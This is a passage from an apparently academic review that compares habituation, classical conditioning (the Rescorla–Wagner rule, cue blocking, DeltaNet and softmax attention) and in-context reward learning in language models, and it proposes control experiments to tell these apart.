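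**Dishabituation: not tested.** No prompt interrupted the copies with a different word and then returned to the original.

The experiment therefore gives partial evidence for one of the two necessary features and none for the other. Wang took the idea from semantic satiation, in which a word seems to lose its meaning after a person repeats it many times, but uses "satiation-like" only to describe the shape of a curve and explicitly does not claim a mechanism like human fatigue. The repeated copies made the noun less likely one clause later but more likely right after the block, so the model had not lost its ability to produce the noun.

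### What "rest" could mean for a model

Recovery is hard to test because a language model has no clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that a model is idle between messages and can infer how much time has passed only from the text it receives next. An hour's pause changes nothing if the prompt stays the same. Starting a new conversation removes the repeated input, which would end any effect of the prompt, whether or not that effect was habituation.

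An experimenter could write "three hours passed" in the prompt, but this would test what the model learned about time from its training text. Such notes may also have little effect. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), stating the time between messages did not bring most models' decisions about using tools closer to people's, and the few improvements were at most 4%. Agents can look up the time, but the answer reaches them as text. They did so in 157 of 168 cases without a date in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026). *ChronoState* (2026) supplies elapsed time as a hidden number outside the prompt, which is closer to real rest, but ordinary language models have no such input.

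The most practical substitute for a rest is a stretch of unrelated text, but that text is itself a stimulus. Smart and colleagues describe a similar problem with nickel oxide, whose response to repeated pulses of hydrogen weakened and recovered only after a counter-stimulus such as ozone. They call this elicited recovery, and use intrinsic recovery for cases that need only the absence of the stimulus. A model that recovered after unrelated text would show elicited recovery at best.

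### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment needs a model whose average curve clearly falls after its peak, such as Qwen2.5 14B, which peaks at three copies. Each prompt below would end with the same test sentence, "The word I keep thinking about is".

| Feature | Test prompt | Comparison prompt | Habituation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 30 × "river", unrelated text, 3 × "river" | The same text, then 33 × "river" | "river" is more likely in the test prompt |
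| Specificity | 30 × "river", 3 × "lamp" | 33 × "lamp" | "lamp" is more likely in the test prompt |
| Dishabituation | 30 × "river", 1 × "lamp", 3 × "river" | 1 × "lamp", then 33 × "river" | "river" is more likely in the test prompt |

The prompts for recovery and dishabituation contain the same words in a different order, so neither length nor the number of copies could explain a difference in results. The experimenter would vary the length of the unrelated text and use many nouns. Because the probabilities add up to 100%, "lamp" could become less likely only because "river" became more likely. Scoring each noun against a fixed set of nouns absent from the prompt would avoid this. Removing any copy-suppression heads would then show whether they cause the fall in probability.

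### How little habituation needs

Even a model that passed every test would not have shown much. Smart and colleagues derive decline and recovery from a single fading memory and a rule for using it:

> dx/dt = βu − αx
>
> y = u / (1 + xᴺ)

Here u is the strength of the stimulus, x is the memory and y is the response. The memory grows with stimulation at a rate set by β and fades at a rate set by α. N, which is at least 1, sets how sharply the memory weakens the response. In a simplified version, each stimulus adds 1 to the memory, the memory halves before the next stimulus, and the response is 1/(1 + x). The responses are then 1, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53, approaching 0.5. If the experimenter then skips five stimuli, the next response recovers to 0.97.

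A system needs some nonlinearity to habituate. In a linear system, the response to two stimuli is the sum of the responses to each alone, so the first stimulus cannot weaken the response to the second. A simple circuit can habituate to voltage pulses, with a diode providing the nonlinearity and a capacitor the memory. *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that contracts when disturbed, also habituates. *Training Ecosystems* (2026) found habituation in simulated ecosystems when the repeated disturbance exceeded about 80% of the population size. Small additions to the equations, such as a second input, can also produce specificity and dishabituation.

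A capacitor loses its charge over time, but a transformer's attention can retrieve an early token as readily as a recent one, so its design does not guarantee that a habituated response will recover. If the response did recover, that ability would probably have come from training. This would be informative about transformers, but not evidence of anything more advanced than habituation.

*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation in some animals can be specific to the setting in which it took place, which suggests that the animal has associated the stimulus with the setting. The equivalent in a language model would be a decline in its response to repeated input that appears when the test has the same setting as the earlier copies, such as the same speaker or document, and disappears when only the setting changes.

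## Does in-context memory behave like classical conditioning?

Classical conditioning is level 2 in Thomas's hierarchy. Unlike habituation, it involves two events, a cue and the outcome that follows it. The simplest theory is that animals keep count of how often the two occur together, but Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) point out that cue blocking, a result Leon Kamin published in 1969, challenges any theory in which co-occurrence is enough to form an association. In cue blocking, a new cue gains little strength when a cue shown with it already predicts the outcome. For example, suppose an animal has learned that a light comes before food, and the experimenter then adds a tone to the light. The animal learns little about the tone, even though food still follows every time.

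### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained cue blocking with a rule in which animals learn only when the outcome differs from what they expected. On each trial, the strength of every cue present changes by:

> ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, describe software that simulates this rule and several rivals. They define the symbols as follows:

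- V is a cue's associative strength, or how strongly it predicts the outcome. ΔV is the change in V on one trial.
- α is the salience of the cue, such as the loudness of a tone, and β is the salience of the outcome. Their product is the learning rate.
- λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. It is zero on trials without the outcome.
- ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present on the trial.

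The part in brackets is the prediction error. Some older rules also used an error, but they subtracted only the strength of the cue being updated. Rescorla and Wagner subtracted the summed strength of all the cues present, so cues that appear together compete for the same error.

With a learning rate of 0.3 and an outcome with λ = 1, cue A's strength starts at zero and rises by 0.3 on its first pairing with the outcome. The error is then 0.7, so A gains 0.21 on the second pairing. Each pairing reduces the error to 70% of its previous value, so after eight pairings the error is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, and A's strength is about 0.94. The experimenter then presents A and a new cue B together, followed by the same outcome. Because A already accounts for most of the outcome, B gains only 0.3 × 0.06, or about 0.02, on the first joint trial, and less on each later one.

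In the control condition, the first eight pairings use an unrelated cue, C, so the joint trials with A and B start with the full error of 1. The blocking index is 1 minus the ratio of B's strength in the test condition to its strength in the control. A rule that only counts co-occurrences, adding 0.3 per pairing, gives B the same strength in both conditions.

| Rule | B's strength if A came first | B's strength if C came first | Blocking index |
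|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla–Wagner | 0.029 | 0.500 | 0.94 |
| Counting co-occurrences | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

The index equals 1 − 0.7⁸ regardless of the number of joint trials, because the associative strength B gains is proportional to the error that remains after training on A.

The rule also explains extinction, in which a response weakens when the cue keeps appearing without the outcome. On those trials λ is zero, so the error is negative and the cue loses strength. The rule cannot explain latent inhibition, in which an animal that has been exposed to a cue many times without consequences is later slow to learn what it predicts. During the early exposures λ and V are both zero, so there is no error and the cue's strength does not change. In rival theories, attention to a cue varies with experience. In the Pearce–Kaye–Hall model, one of the models in PALMS, attention falls on every trial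 without a surprise, so a familiar cue begins training with a low learning rate.

### How an attention layer stores associations

*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) compared these rules with the ways attention layers store information. An attention head computes two lists of numbers from each token: a key, which determines what the token matches, and a value, which is the information the token contributes. To retrieve information, the head computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the keys.

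Standard transformers use softmax attention, which keeps the key and value of every past token. The closer a token's key is to the query, the more of the head's attention that token gets. The computation per token grows with the length of the text, so engineers developed linear attention, which keeps only a fixed-size grid of numbers called the memory state. Each new token changes the state, and the head retrieves a value by multiplying the query by the state.

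Qiao's correspondence treats each token as one conditioning trial:

| Conditioning experiment | Attention layer |
|---|---|
| Cue | Key |
| Outcome | Value |
| Associative strength, V | Memory state |
| Learning rate, αβ | Write rate, β |
| Cue presented at the test | Query |

For example, suppose a layer has two cues, A and B, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one outcome with value 1. The memory state is then two numbers, one for each cue. When both cues appear, the key is (1, 1), and multiplying it by the state adds the two numbers. This sum is the layer's current prediction from both cues, which is ΣV in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

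Plain linear attention writes to the state by adding the key times the value:

> new state = old state + key × value

Each time A and B appear with the outcome, both numbers go up by 1. This update doesn't depend on the existing prediction, so plain linear attention only counts co-occurrences.

DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, first retrieves what the state already predicts for the key, and then writes only the difference:

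> new state = old state + β × key × (value − prediction)

When A and B are both present, V changes by β(1 − ΣV) for each. Writing λ for the value, which is 1 here, and αβ for β gives the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In 1981, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto noticed that this rule was the same as the delta rule, which engineers had used since 1960. DeltaNet is named after the delta rule. Qiao extended the match to keys, values and queries and used it to predict behaviour.

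Softmax attention has no error-correcting rule because it has no state to correct. Adding a token doesn't change the earlier keys and values. If cue B appeared with cue A before the outcome, a later query for B matches those joint trials and retrieves the outcome, whether or not A already predicted it.

DeltaNet's update rule and the Rescorla–Wagner rule are the same equation, so no experiment is needed to show that they match. But the comparison assumes that keys behave like the cues in a conditioning experiment. In a trained network, the weights determine the keys, two different cues can have similar keys, and the key used to look up a cue can differ from the key used to store it.

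### What follows from the equations

For forward cue blocking, in which A is trained alone first, the equations give DeltaNet an index of 0.94 in the example above and plain linear attention 0. Adding a forgetting rate, as in a variant called Gated DeltaNet, makes cue blocking temporary. When the state keeps 90% of its contents at each step, the index falls from 0.71 after one joint trial to 0.16 after 16 joint trials, because A's association fades while B's grows stronger.

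In backward cue blocking, the trials with both cues come before the trials with one cue alone. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes the effect in rats. The rats first learn that a light and a tone together lead to food, then that the light alone does, and afterward they respond less to the tone. They seem to reassess the tone even though it is absent from the later trials. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this effect because it updates only the cues that are present, and associative theories that can produce it need additional mechanisms.

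Backward cue blocking also distinguishes two kinds of layer that engineers often group together. DeltaNet makes one correction per token and then discards the trial, while MesaNet uses least squares to find the strengths that best fit all the trials so far. Strengths of 0.5 each for A and B fit the joint trials, but once A alone also leads to the full outcome, only strengths of 1 for A and 0 for B fit every trial. In Qiao's calculations, the response to B fell from 0.500 to 0.0001 under least squares and stayed at 0.500 in DeltaNet. When the two cues had similar keys, DeltaNet's response to B rose, because training A also strengthened B. Qiao derived and simulated these results but did not test backward cue blocking in trained networks.

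It is also uncertain whether people reliably show backward cue blocking. Vogel, Glynn and Wagner (2015) found reliable forward blocking in human causal learning but no reliable backward blocking. A layer that doesn't show backward blocking could therefore still resemble human learning.

The equations also predict what happens in re-pairing, where A is followed first by one outcome and later by another. At a learning rate of 0.3, eight new pairings leave DeltaNet with 0.7⁸, or 6%, of the original association. Plain linear attention keeps all of the original association and adds the new one. With equal numbers of old and new trials, softmax attention returns an equal mixture of the two outcomes, because it averages over identical keys.

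### What the trained networks did

Qiao trained networks of one or two layers, with four attention heads each, to test whether these differences remain after training. Each training sequence contained 4 to 16 random pairs of cues and outcomes, represented as lists of numbers rather than words, and the network had to recall the outcome for a given cue. The training included no conditioning experiments.

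Cue blocking is harder to measure in a trained network than in an equation. A weak memory of an outcome can still point in the right direction, so measuring direction alone may not reveal that the memory is weak. Qiao therefore added a summation test, which presents B together with a cue G that predicts a different outcome. If earlier training with A has blocked B, the network's answer leans towards G's outcome; otherwise, it is a mixture of both outcomes.

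The table compares the equations with the one-layer networks. The number of trials differs between the columns, and the two measures of cue blocking use different scales, so only the order of the three types of attention is comparable.

| Test | Attention | Equations and simulations | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward cue blocking | Plain linear | 0 | 0.020 |
| | DeltaNet | 0.942 | 0.259 |
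| | Softmax | 0 | 0.006 |
| Response lost in extinction | Plain linear | 0% | 0.3% |
| | DeltaNet | 97% | 13.9% |
| | Softmax | 50% | 94.2% |
| Original association left after re-pairing | Plain linear | 100% | 68.9% |
| | DeltaNet | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| | Softmax | 50% | 67.6% |

After training, **forward cue blocking** still appeared in DeltaNet but was close to zero in the other two, in both one-layer and two-layer networks. It also grew as the number of solo pairings with A rose from one to four, as the formula predicts. On the measure of direction alone, though, DeltaNet's index was only 0.08. To find where the effect weakened, Qiao replayed the memory updates inside each head. At the write rates the heads had learned, the formula predicted 0.96, but the average inside the heads was 0.47, mainly because the key for A and B together was not the sum of their separate keys. Later parts of the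 network weakened the effect further. When the test cues became more alike, the summation score fell from 0.259 to 0.170 but remained well above that of plain linear attention.

**Extinction** fits the theory less well. DeltaNet's response to a cue fell by 13.9% after the cue stopped predicting the outcome, but it also fell by 9.3% when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials, so about two-thirds of the loss may have had nothing to do with extinction. A test with two cues gives better evidence of a cue-specific effect, because the response to the extinguished cue fell by 10.5% and the response to the other by 1.6%. Softmax attention lost far more of its response than the equations predict, but the size of the loss depended heavily on how Qiao encoded the cues. In the table, each cue used a few numbers of its own, with zeros elsewhere. When each cue was spread across all the numbers,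 softmax networks lost only 3 to 5%.

**Re-pairing** a cue with a new outcome produced one of the clearest differences. DeltaNet nearly replaced the old outcome, while the other two kept about two-thirds of the original association. Softmax networks can still favour the latest outcome, probably if their training rewards doing so. In a separate recall task where every cue changed its outcome partway through, they scored 1.000 and DeltaNet scored 0.964.

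**Renewal** is the return of an extinguished response when the context changes. An animal might learn in one room that a tone predicts food, stop responding when the tone comes without food in a second room, and respond again when returned to the first. This suggests that extinction adds a second memory tied to the context and leaves the first intact. Qiao used an extra token to represent the context. In softmax networks, the response increased by 39% with one layer and 44% with two, beyond what the cue and the context would add separately. The original trials were still in memory, and restoring the first context made them a better match for the query.

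Eighteen of 21 networks with error-correcting rules such as DeltaNet's showed no renewal, but this is weak evidence that error correction prevents renewal. Most of the DeltaNet networks barely extinguished, so they had little lost response to recover. The three networks that did show renewal were among those that had extinguished most strongly, and two of them showed larger increases than the softmax averages.

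Spontaneous recovery, the return of a response after rest, is a classic finding about extinction as well as habituation. In two-layer DeltaNet networks, the largest average recovery of an extinguished response after a run of unrelated pairs was 0.3% in the main experiment, which controlled for two other causes of apparent recovery. The networks had initially seemed to recover 8%, but Qiao found that some test positions were beyond the range used in training, and that the networks also tended to respond to unfamiliar cues with the recent outcome.

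Animals show both cue blocking and renewal. In these experiments, DeltaNet showed cue blocking with little sign of renewal, and softmax attention showed renewal without cue blocking, so neither reproduced the animal pattern.

### What this implies for large language models

Some large models now combine softmax attention with linear layers. The linear layers are error-correcting in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, but not in MiniMax-01. Qiao predicts that this difference affects whether a late correction in a prompt replaces an earlier statement or blends with it, and that hybrid models may show renewal through their softmax layers. No one has tested either prediction in a full-scale model.

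Standard transformers are even harder to predict from Qiao's results. The two-layer softmax networks showed almost no cue blocking, but language models have many more layers, with other components between them, and are trained on text instead of random pairs. Other researchers have shown that transformers can perform gradient descent within a prompt, and the delta rule is one step of gradient descent. A deep softmax model could therefore correct errors across several layers even though no single layer does.

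There appear to be no direct tests of cue blocking, latent inhibition or extinction in large language models. The closest is *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes 100 items labelled "classical conditioning". In a typical item, a keyword or tool leads to failures over four turns, two unrelated turns follow, and then the keyword or tool reappears. The model passes if its first response avoids the problem. Of the 17 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 69.7%, GPT-5 scored 64.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 41.7%, while five doctoral students all scored 100%. None of the models is newer than 2025.

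These items are closer to avoidance learning than to classical conditioning, because the model's own choice determines whether the failure happens again. They also lack a control in which the cue and the failure occur equally often but not together, so a high score could reflect a habit the model already had. Scores ranged across tasks from 4% for avoiding jargon after it seemed to have confused the user to 72% for preferring a particular directory, and the model's existing habits might explain much of that range. The benchmark includes matched control prompts for priming, so the same approach would be possible for conditioning.

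Two other works apply the Rescorla–Wagner rule to large models by analogy. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mixed accurate and inappropriate passages in prompts and found that the first few inappropriate passages did the most harm. One fake news item among 20 accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%. The paper treats each passage's share of influence as its associative strength and requires the shares to add up to 1, which is also its value for λ. ΣV therefore always equals λ, so the error is always zero and the standard rule predicts no learning. The paper's adapted rule avoids this by giving the other passages a different weight in the sum. This rule fits a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, but many other formulas would too. The experiment also has no cue that appears first alone and then with another cue.

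Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the analogy in *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, proposing that rare passages have outsized effects because they are surprising. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, however, learning depends on how surprising the outcome is, and a cue gains no advantage from being rare. They acknowledge that no full model of the process exists yet.

Other experiments study associations in language models without making cues compete. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) gave six models pairs of items to learn in a prompt and measured how the models' internal representations changed. Moderately similar items became more distinct, especially when the new pairing conflicted with what the model had learned in training. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) adapted a task in which people see 20 to 100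 trials with one possible cause and judge whether it affects the outcome. This task can't test cue blocking, which requires at least two cues.

### Evidence that models respond to prediction error

The evidence is better for one part of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, that larger prediction errors produce larger changes. It comes from structural priming, the tendency to reuse the grammar of a recent sentence. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found that surprising structures prime language models more strongly, as they do people. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) gives the argument linking this to learning: if a model updates in proportion to its error, a sentence that violates its expectations should change its later behaviour more.

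Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether language models adapt more after larger prediction errors. The study used 24 models of up to 70 billion weights and sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, until "ran" rules that out. After such a sentence, the models predicted similar sentences better, and in 21 of 22 models this adaptation was larger when the correction had been more surprising. Ding also kept the start of each sentence fixed and changed only its ending. More surprising endings produced more adaptation in three models, but the effect was near zero in two others, which had also shown no relation between surprise and adaptation in the first analysis.

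The results are consistent with error-driven learning, but they don't show that cues compete. A rule that computes a separate error for each cue would also produce larger updates after a surprise, but it would not produce blocking. Testing whether a model uses a single error based on the cues' combined prediction requires an experiment with two cues.

Ding's models also kept traces of readings they had rejected. After reading a noun as an object and then correcting this, they were more likely to treat a noun as an object in the next sentence. The effect was about three-quarters as large as after a sentence in which the noun really was an object. Almost all of it disappeared when Ding replaced the internal states that the models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights had computed for "the deer" before the correction. This fits with softmax attention, which keeps old tokens unchanged.

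In another test, which resembles re-pairing, a later sentence corrected an earlier statement. The old value still influenced predictions in eight of nine models, but in most of those eight the influence came through tokens after the original statement. Retrieving the original tokens, as Qiao's networks do, therefore does not fully explain the influence.

### Causal reasoning, textbooks and cue blocking

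If a large model did show cue blocking, it might have reached the answer by reasoning. Suppose a prompt says that a plant food makes flowers grow, and then that a mixture of the food and a new powder has the same result. A careful reader would conclude that the powder may do nothing, because the food alone explains the growth. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tests language models on this kind of inference, known as explaining away, but tells them in advance which causes produce the effect, so they do not need to learn the associations from trials.

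A model might also recall the answer from a textbook, as it could if the question were about Pavlov's dogs. In a sample conversation in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), an AI tutor explains the extinction of a conditioned response and adds that the response can recover spontaneously.

Psychologists also disagree about whether cue blocking in people depends on deliberate reasoning. Schmidt and De Houwer found no cue blocking in two large online studies in which the cues were irrelevant to the participants' task, which suggests that people may need to reason about the cues for blocking to occur. But Vogel and colleagues found that a second task that burdened memory had no demonstrable effect on forward blocking, which is easier to explain if blocking does not depend on deliberate reasoning. Evidence that a model behaves like people would therefore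 not settle which mechanism the model uses.

The most informative control would keep the trials the same and change the story that describes them. In one version, A and B are chemicals that might cause a liquid to glow. In the other, they are warning lamps, and the outcome is the fault that turned them on, which the prompt reveals after the lamps. If one chemical already explains the glow, there is less reason to think the other causes it too, but two lamps can both be good signs of the same fault. Causal reasoning therefore predicts cue blocking for the chemicals but not for the lamps. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts it for both, because the cues, outcomes and order are identical.

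Other changes to the prompt would help to separate the three explanations:

| Change to the prompt | Error correction predicts | Causal reasoning predicts | Textbook recall predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues become effects of the outcome | Cue blocking remains | Cue blocking disappears | Cue blocking remains if the design is recognisable |
| Invented cues and an unfamiliar setting | Cue blocking remains | Cue blocking remains | Cue blocking weakens |
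| A's solo trials move to the end | No cue blocking with one-step correction | Cue blocking remains | No clear prediction |
| Most unrelated cues also lead to the outcome | B's strength stays the same | B seems a more likely cause | No clear prediction |

The last change comes from *Uncertainty and blocking in human causal learning*, which found in two experiments that people rated a blocked cue as a more likely cause when most other cues led to the outcome. This would be expected if they were unsure about the cue and judged it by how often cues generally led to the outcome. A language model could produce a similar effect by copying a frequent word, so the experimenter would also need to check whether the answers for other cues rose by the same amount.

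Asking questions during a trial can also affect whether blocking appears. In *Contrasting associative and statistical theories of contingency judgments*, cue blocking did not appear when people answered questions between the cue and the outcomes, but it did when they only watched. An experimenter can avoid such questions with a language model by presenting complete trials and then measuring the probability the model assigns to the outcome immediately after B. The model also couldn't write out its reasoning, although it could still reason without doing so.

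## Do language models learn from reward in the prompt?

In operant conditioning, level 3 in Thomas's hierarchy, the learner repeats an act because of what followed it. A rat that presses a lever more often after getting food has probably learned this way, but the experimenter has to show that the pressing would not have increased if the food had come whether or not the rat pressed.

For a language model, the main rival explanation is imitation. Models continue patterns, so an act that already appears in the prompt becomes more likely whether or not it brought a reward. Suppose a prompt records four presses of two made-up buttons:

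> Pressed dax: 0 points
>
> Pressed wug: 1 point
>
> Pressed dax: 0 points
>
> Pressed dax: 0 points

A model that imitates should press "dax" next, because "dax" is both the most frequent and the most recent choice, while a model that learns from reward should press "wug". If the experimenter swaps the points but keeps the presses the same, only the model that learns from reward should change its choice.

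Animal psychologists often use a yoked control, in which one animal's rewards depend on what it does and its partner gets the same rewards at the same moments regardless of what it does. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied this design to in-weights learning. The two model copies in each pair received identical rewards during training, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair. Rewards that carry no information can also raise scores during training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the results differed between the versions. Improvement under random rewards therefore depends partly on what a model could already do.

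Researchers use the term in-context reinforcement learning when a model's attempts improve as its earlier attempts and their rewards accumulate in its prompt. The term implies that the rewards cause the improvement, but researchers need control experiments to show this.

### Learning labels by trial and error

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, had models sort short queries into categories without showing them a list of the categories. In one task, the queries came from bank customers and there were 77 possible labels, such as "declined transfer". After each guess, the model got a sentence saying whether the guess was right, but it was never given the correct label after a wrong guess. It then moved on to the next query.

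When every past guess stayed in the prompt, the models mostly failed to learn. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the bank queries fell from 17% to 10%. The models did learn when the harness, the software that assembles the prompt, deleted every wrong guess. In the most stable version, the harness also included each correct guess with a probability of 10%, so the prompt kept changing and the model tried more labels. With this method, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the bank queries rose from 6% to 72%. Models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights improved, and larger models generally reached higher accuracy.

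The controls show what the feedback contributed. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the bank queries and on a task with 150 labels, using the method that samples past guesses:

| Past guesses in the prompt | 77 labels | 150 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 17% | 25% |
| Correct guesses only | 66% | 81% |
| All guesses, true feedback | 46% | 58% |
| All guesses, inverted feedback | 28% | 45% |
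| All guesses, no feedback | 31% | 39% |
| Wrong guesses only | 21% | 21% |

The gains with no feedback or inverted feedback were 11 to 20 points here, though Monea and colleagues describe them as negligible. Familiar label names probably help, since the earlier guesses in the prompt show the model what kind of label to use. The comparison closest to the operant test is between true and inverted feedback when the harness deletes nothing. True feedback gave 18 more points on one task and 13 on the other. The model made new guesses in each condition, so the prompts also differed in their guesses, but feedback caused that difference.

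In another experiment, each category had a meaningless name, such as "label" followed by a number, so familiar names could not help and a model could find the right one only by trying it. With six categories of question, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 84% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 12% to 89%. On the 150-label task, Llama's accuracy rose from 1% to 28% at best. Without feedback, accuracy did not improve on either the easy or the hard tasks. The models could not have learned these pairings in training, so this is task learning, and it depended on reward.

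It is less clear that the model did all of the learning. The harness used the reward to decide which guesses to keep, and the model then learned from a list of correct examples, as it would from examples written by a person. A comparable experiment with a rat would erase its memory of every press that brought no food. The model and harness together pass the operant test, because their behaviour depends on the consequences of earlier guesses. The smaller gap between true and inverted feedback is better evidence that the model passes on its own.

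### Improving over scored attempts

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) left selection to the model. After each attempt at a problem, they added the attempt and its numerical score to the prompt and asked the model for another attempt. They alternated between instructing it to try something completely different and instructing it to aim for a higher reward.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts. It solved 44% and 47% with two methods in which it criticised its own work in words. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best score across its attempts averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 when the attempts were independent.

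In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself by judging after each step whether it could still reach 24. It received no outside information, so the gain may come from checking its work and avoiding paths it has already tried. ScienceWorld is a better test of learning from consequences because the simulator awards the points.

Song and colleagues found that performance dropped when they set every reward to zero and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. It was also much worse when they removed the rewards and asked only for something different each time. These results suggest that the scores contribute, but none of these controls changes only the reward and leaves what the prompt implies the same. Setting every reward to zero marks every attempt as a failure, and asking for something different changes the instructions as well as the rewards. They did not test whether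 false scores would have worked as well as true ones.

In the experiment that came closest to ruling out prior knowledge, GPT-4.1 mini was given only the titles of 30 papers and asked to write their abstracts. The papers were published after its training ended, so it could not have remembered them. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that an attempt recovered. It rose to 0.59 over 200 attempts, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. Longer abstracts tend to recover more of the wording, however, so part of the gain could come from length. The experiment also compared the method only with other methods, not with the same method under false rewards.

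A separate test used random rewards, but only to study attention. In Qwen3-32B, 29% of the 2,048 attention heads examined attended significantly more or less to an attempt depending on whether its reward was 1 or 10, compared with about 5% expected by chance. More of these heads favoured low-reward attempts than high-reward ones. The model therefore processes the reward, but this does not show that the reward guides its next attempt.

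### False and missing rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran the missing controls. They used 40 tasks from ScienceWorld and two sets of Python programming problems, in which the reward was the share of automatic tests a program passed. As in Song's experiments, attempts and rewards accumulated in the prompt. In four conditions, the model saw true rewards, flipped rewards (the best attempt had the worst score and vice versa), random rewards, or no rewards.

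Qwen3.5-9B improved in every condition. With true rewards it did clearly better than when it had no record of earlier attempts, and it did almost as well in the other three conditions. Flipped rewards slightly lowered its scores on the programming problems. The advantage of true over random rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.028 on one programming set (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098) and 0.005 on the other. These intervals exclude a large benefit from reward but not a small one. The ScienceWorld interval was wider, from about 9 points worse to 8 points better, on a task where final scores spanned about 80 points.

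In that experiment, each condition produced its own attempts. For a stricter comparison, Kwon and colleagues fixed five attempts per programming problem and changed only the rewards attached to them. They tested six models on 30 problems from each set, which makes 360 pairs of a problem and a model, and sorted the pairs into three groups:

| Group | Criterion | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | True rewards did not beat having no earlier attempts | 213 (59%) |
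| Reward-agnostic | True rewards helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 (37%) |
| Reward-sensitive | True rewards helped and beat both random and flipped rewards | 14 (4%) |

The figure of 14 in 360 is hard to interpret as a measure of how often reward matters because of the way the groups are defined. Only 147 pairs improved, so the other 213 had no improvement for reward to explain. If reward had no effect and no two conditions ever had the same score, true rewards would still score highest of the three conditions at least a third of the time by chance. That would put at least 49 of the 147 pairs in the reward-sensitive group. Only 14 were in it, so ties must be common. Ties occur easily, for example when a model solves a problem every time in all conditions, and the criterion counts every tie as reward-agnostic.

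The count cannot show how often reward matters, because ties hide any effect it might have had and some of the 14 may be due to luck. A more informative count would leave out the ties and measure how often true rewards beat flipped ones, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. When attempts accumulated instead of staying fixed, half of the improved tasks in one programming set were reward-sensitive. However, this result came from a single model, and the attempts differed between conditions.

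### How much reward changes copying

In another experiment, Kwon and colleagues measured imitation directly by giving Qwen3.5-9B ten earlier programs for a problem and counting how often its new program had the same structure as one of them. The structures matched 16% of the time even when the model had not seen the earlier programs, because it tends to write similar code. The rate was 34% when it saw the programs without scores and 31% when it saw them with their true scores.

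One experiment separated the effect of exposure from that of reward by measuring how much more likely each token of a program became when that program was in the prompt, with and without a score. For the worst of the ten programs, the log-probability increased by 0.416 without scores. Adding a score changed this increase by at most 0.058, or 14% of the effect of exposure. As expected from reinforcement, the program's true low score made copying less likely, and a false high score made it more likely.

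The 14% compares a scored program with an unscored one. The operant test compares a good score with a bad one, and that difference is twice as large:

| Score shown with the worst program | Increase in log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| True (lowest) | 0.360 |
| None | 0.416 |
| Flipped (highest) | 0.474 |

Going from the lowest score to the highest added 0.114, or 27% of the effect of exposure, so reward was still the weaker influence. For the best program, however, reward raised the copying rate more than exposure did. Exposure alone raised the rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding the program's true score raised it to 3.0%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because all of these rates are small and the paper's two sets of results for flipped scores disagree by up to 0.8 points.

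Position had a stronger effect. When the best program came last in the prompt, the model copied it 13% of the time (15% in the paper's full results) instead of 3%. Adding five more copies of it raised the rate to 23%. The same changes barely affected how often the model copied the worst program, which stayed between 2 and 4%. If position worked by imitation alone, moving either program to the end should have made the model copy it more often. The model may have used the scores, or it may have recognised the better code without them. Moving the programs in a prompt without scores would distinguish these explanations.

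Bad scores did particularly little to discourage repetition. When every program had a score of zero, the model still reproduced one about 27% of the time, and it did so 30% of the time when explicitly told to try a different direction. Monea's models had the same difficulty with wrong guesses. Filling an agent's memory with its failures to help it avoid them may make it more likely to repeat them.

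Some results in the paper's appendix suggest a larger role for reward. In ScienceWorld, flipping numerical rewards had made no visible difference, but flipping rewards written as words, from "failure" to "success", lowered performance. Choosing the highest-scoring attempts for the prompt also worked better than choosing the lowest-scoring ones. The second result fits Monea's finding that a harness can use reward well even when the model does not.

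### Shuffled actions and chaining

Chaining (level 4) depends on the order of actions, so reordering the actions in the examples should make a model that learns a chain from its prompt perform worse. Kwon and colleagues tried this in ScienceWorld, where an attempt is a series of actions, such as focusing on a potato and then moving it to a red box. They shuffled the middle actions of each attempt and kept the first and last in place.

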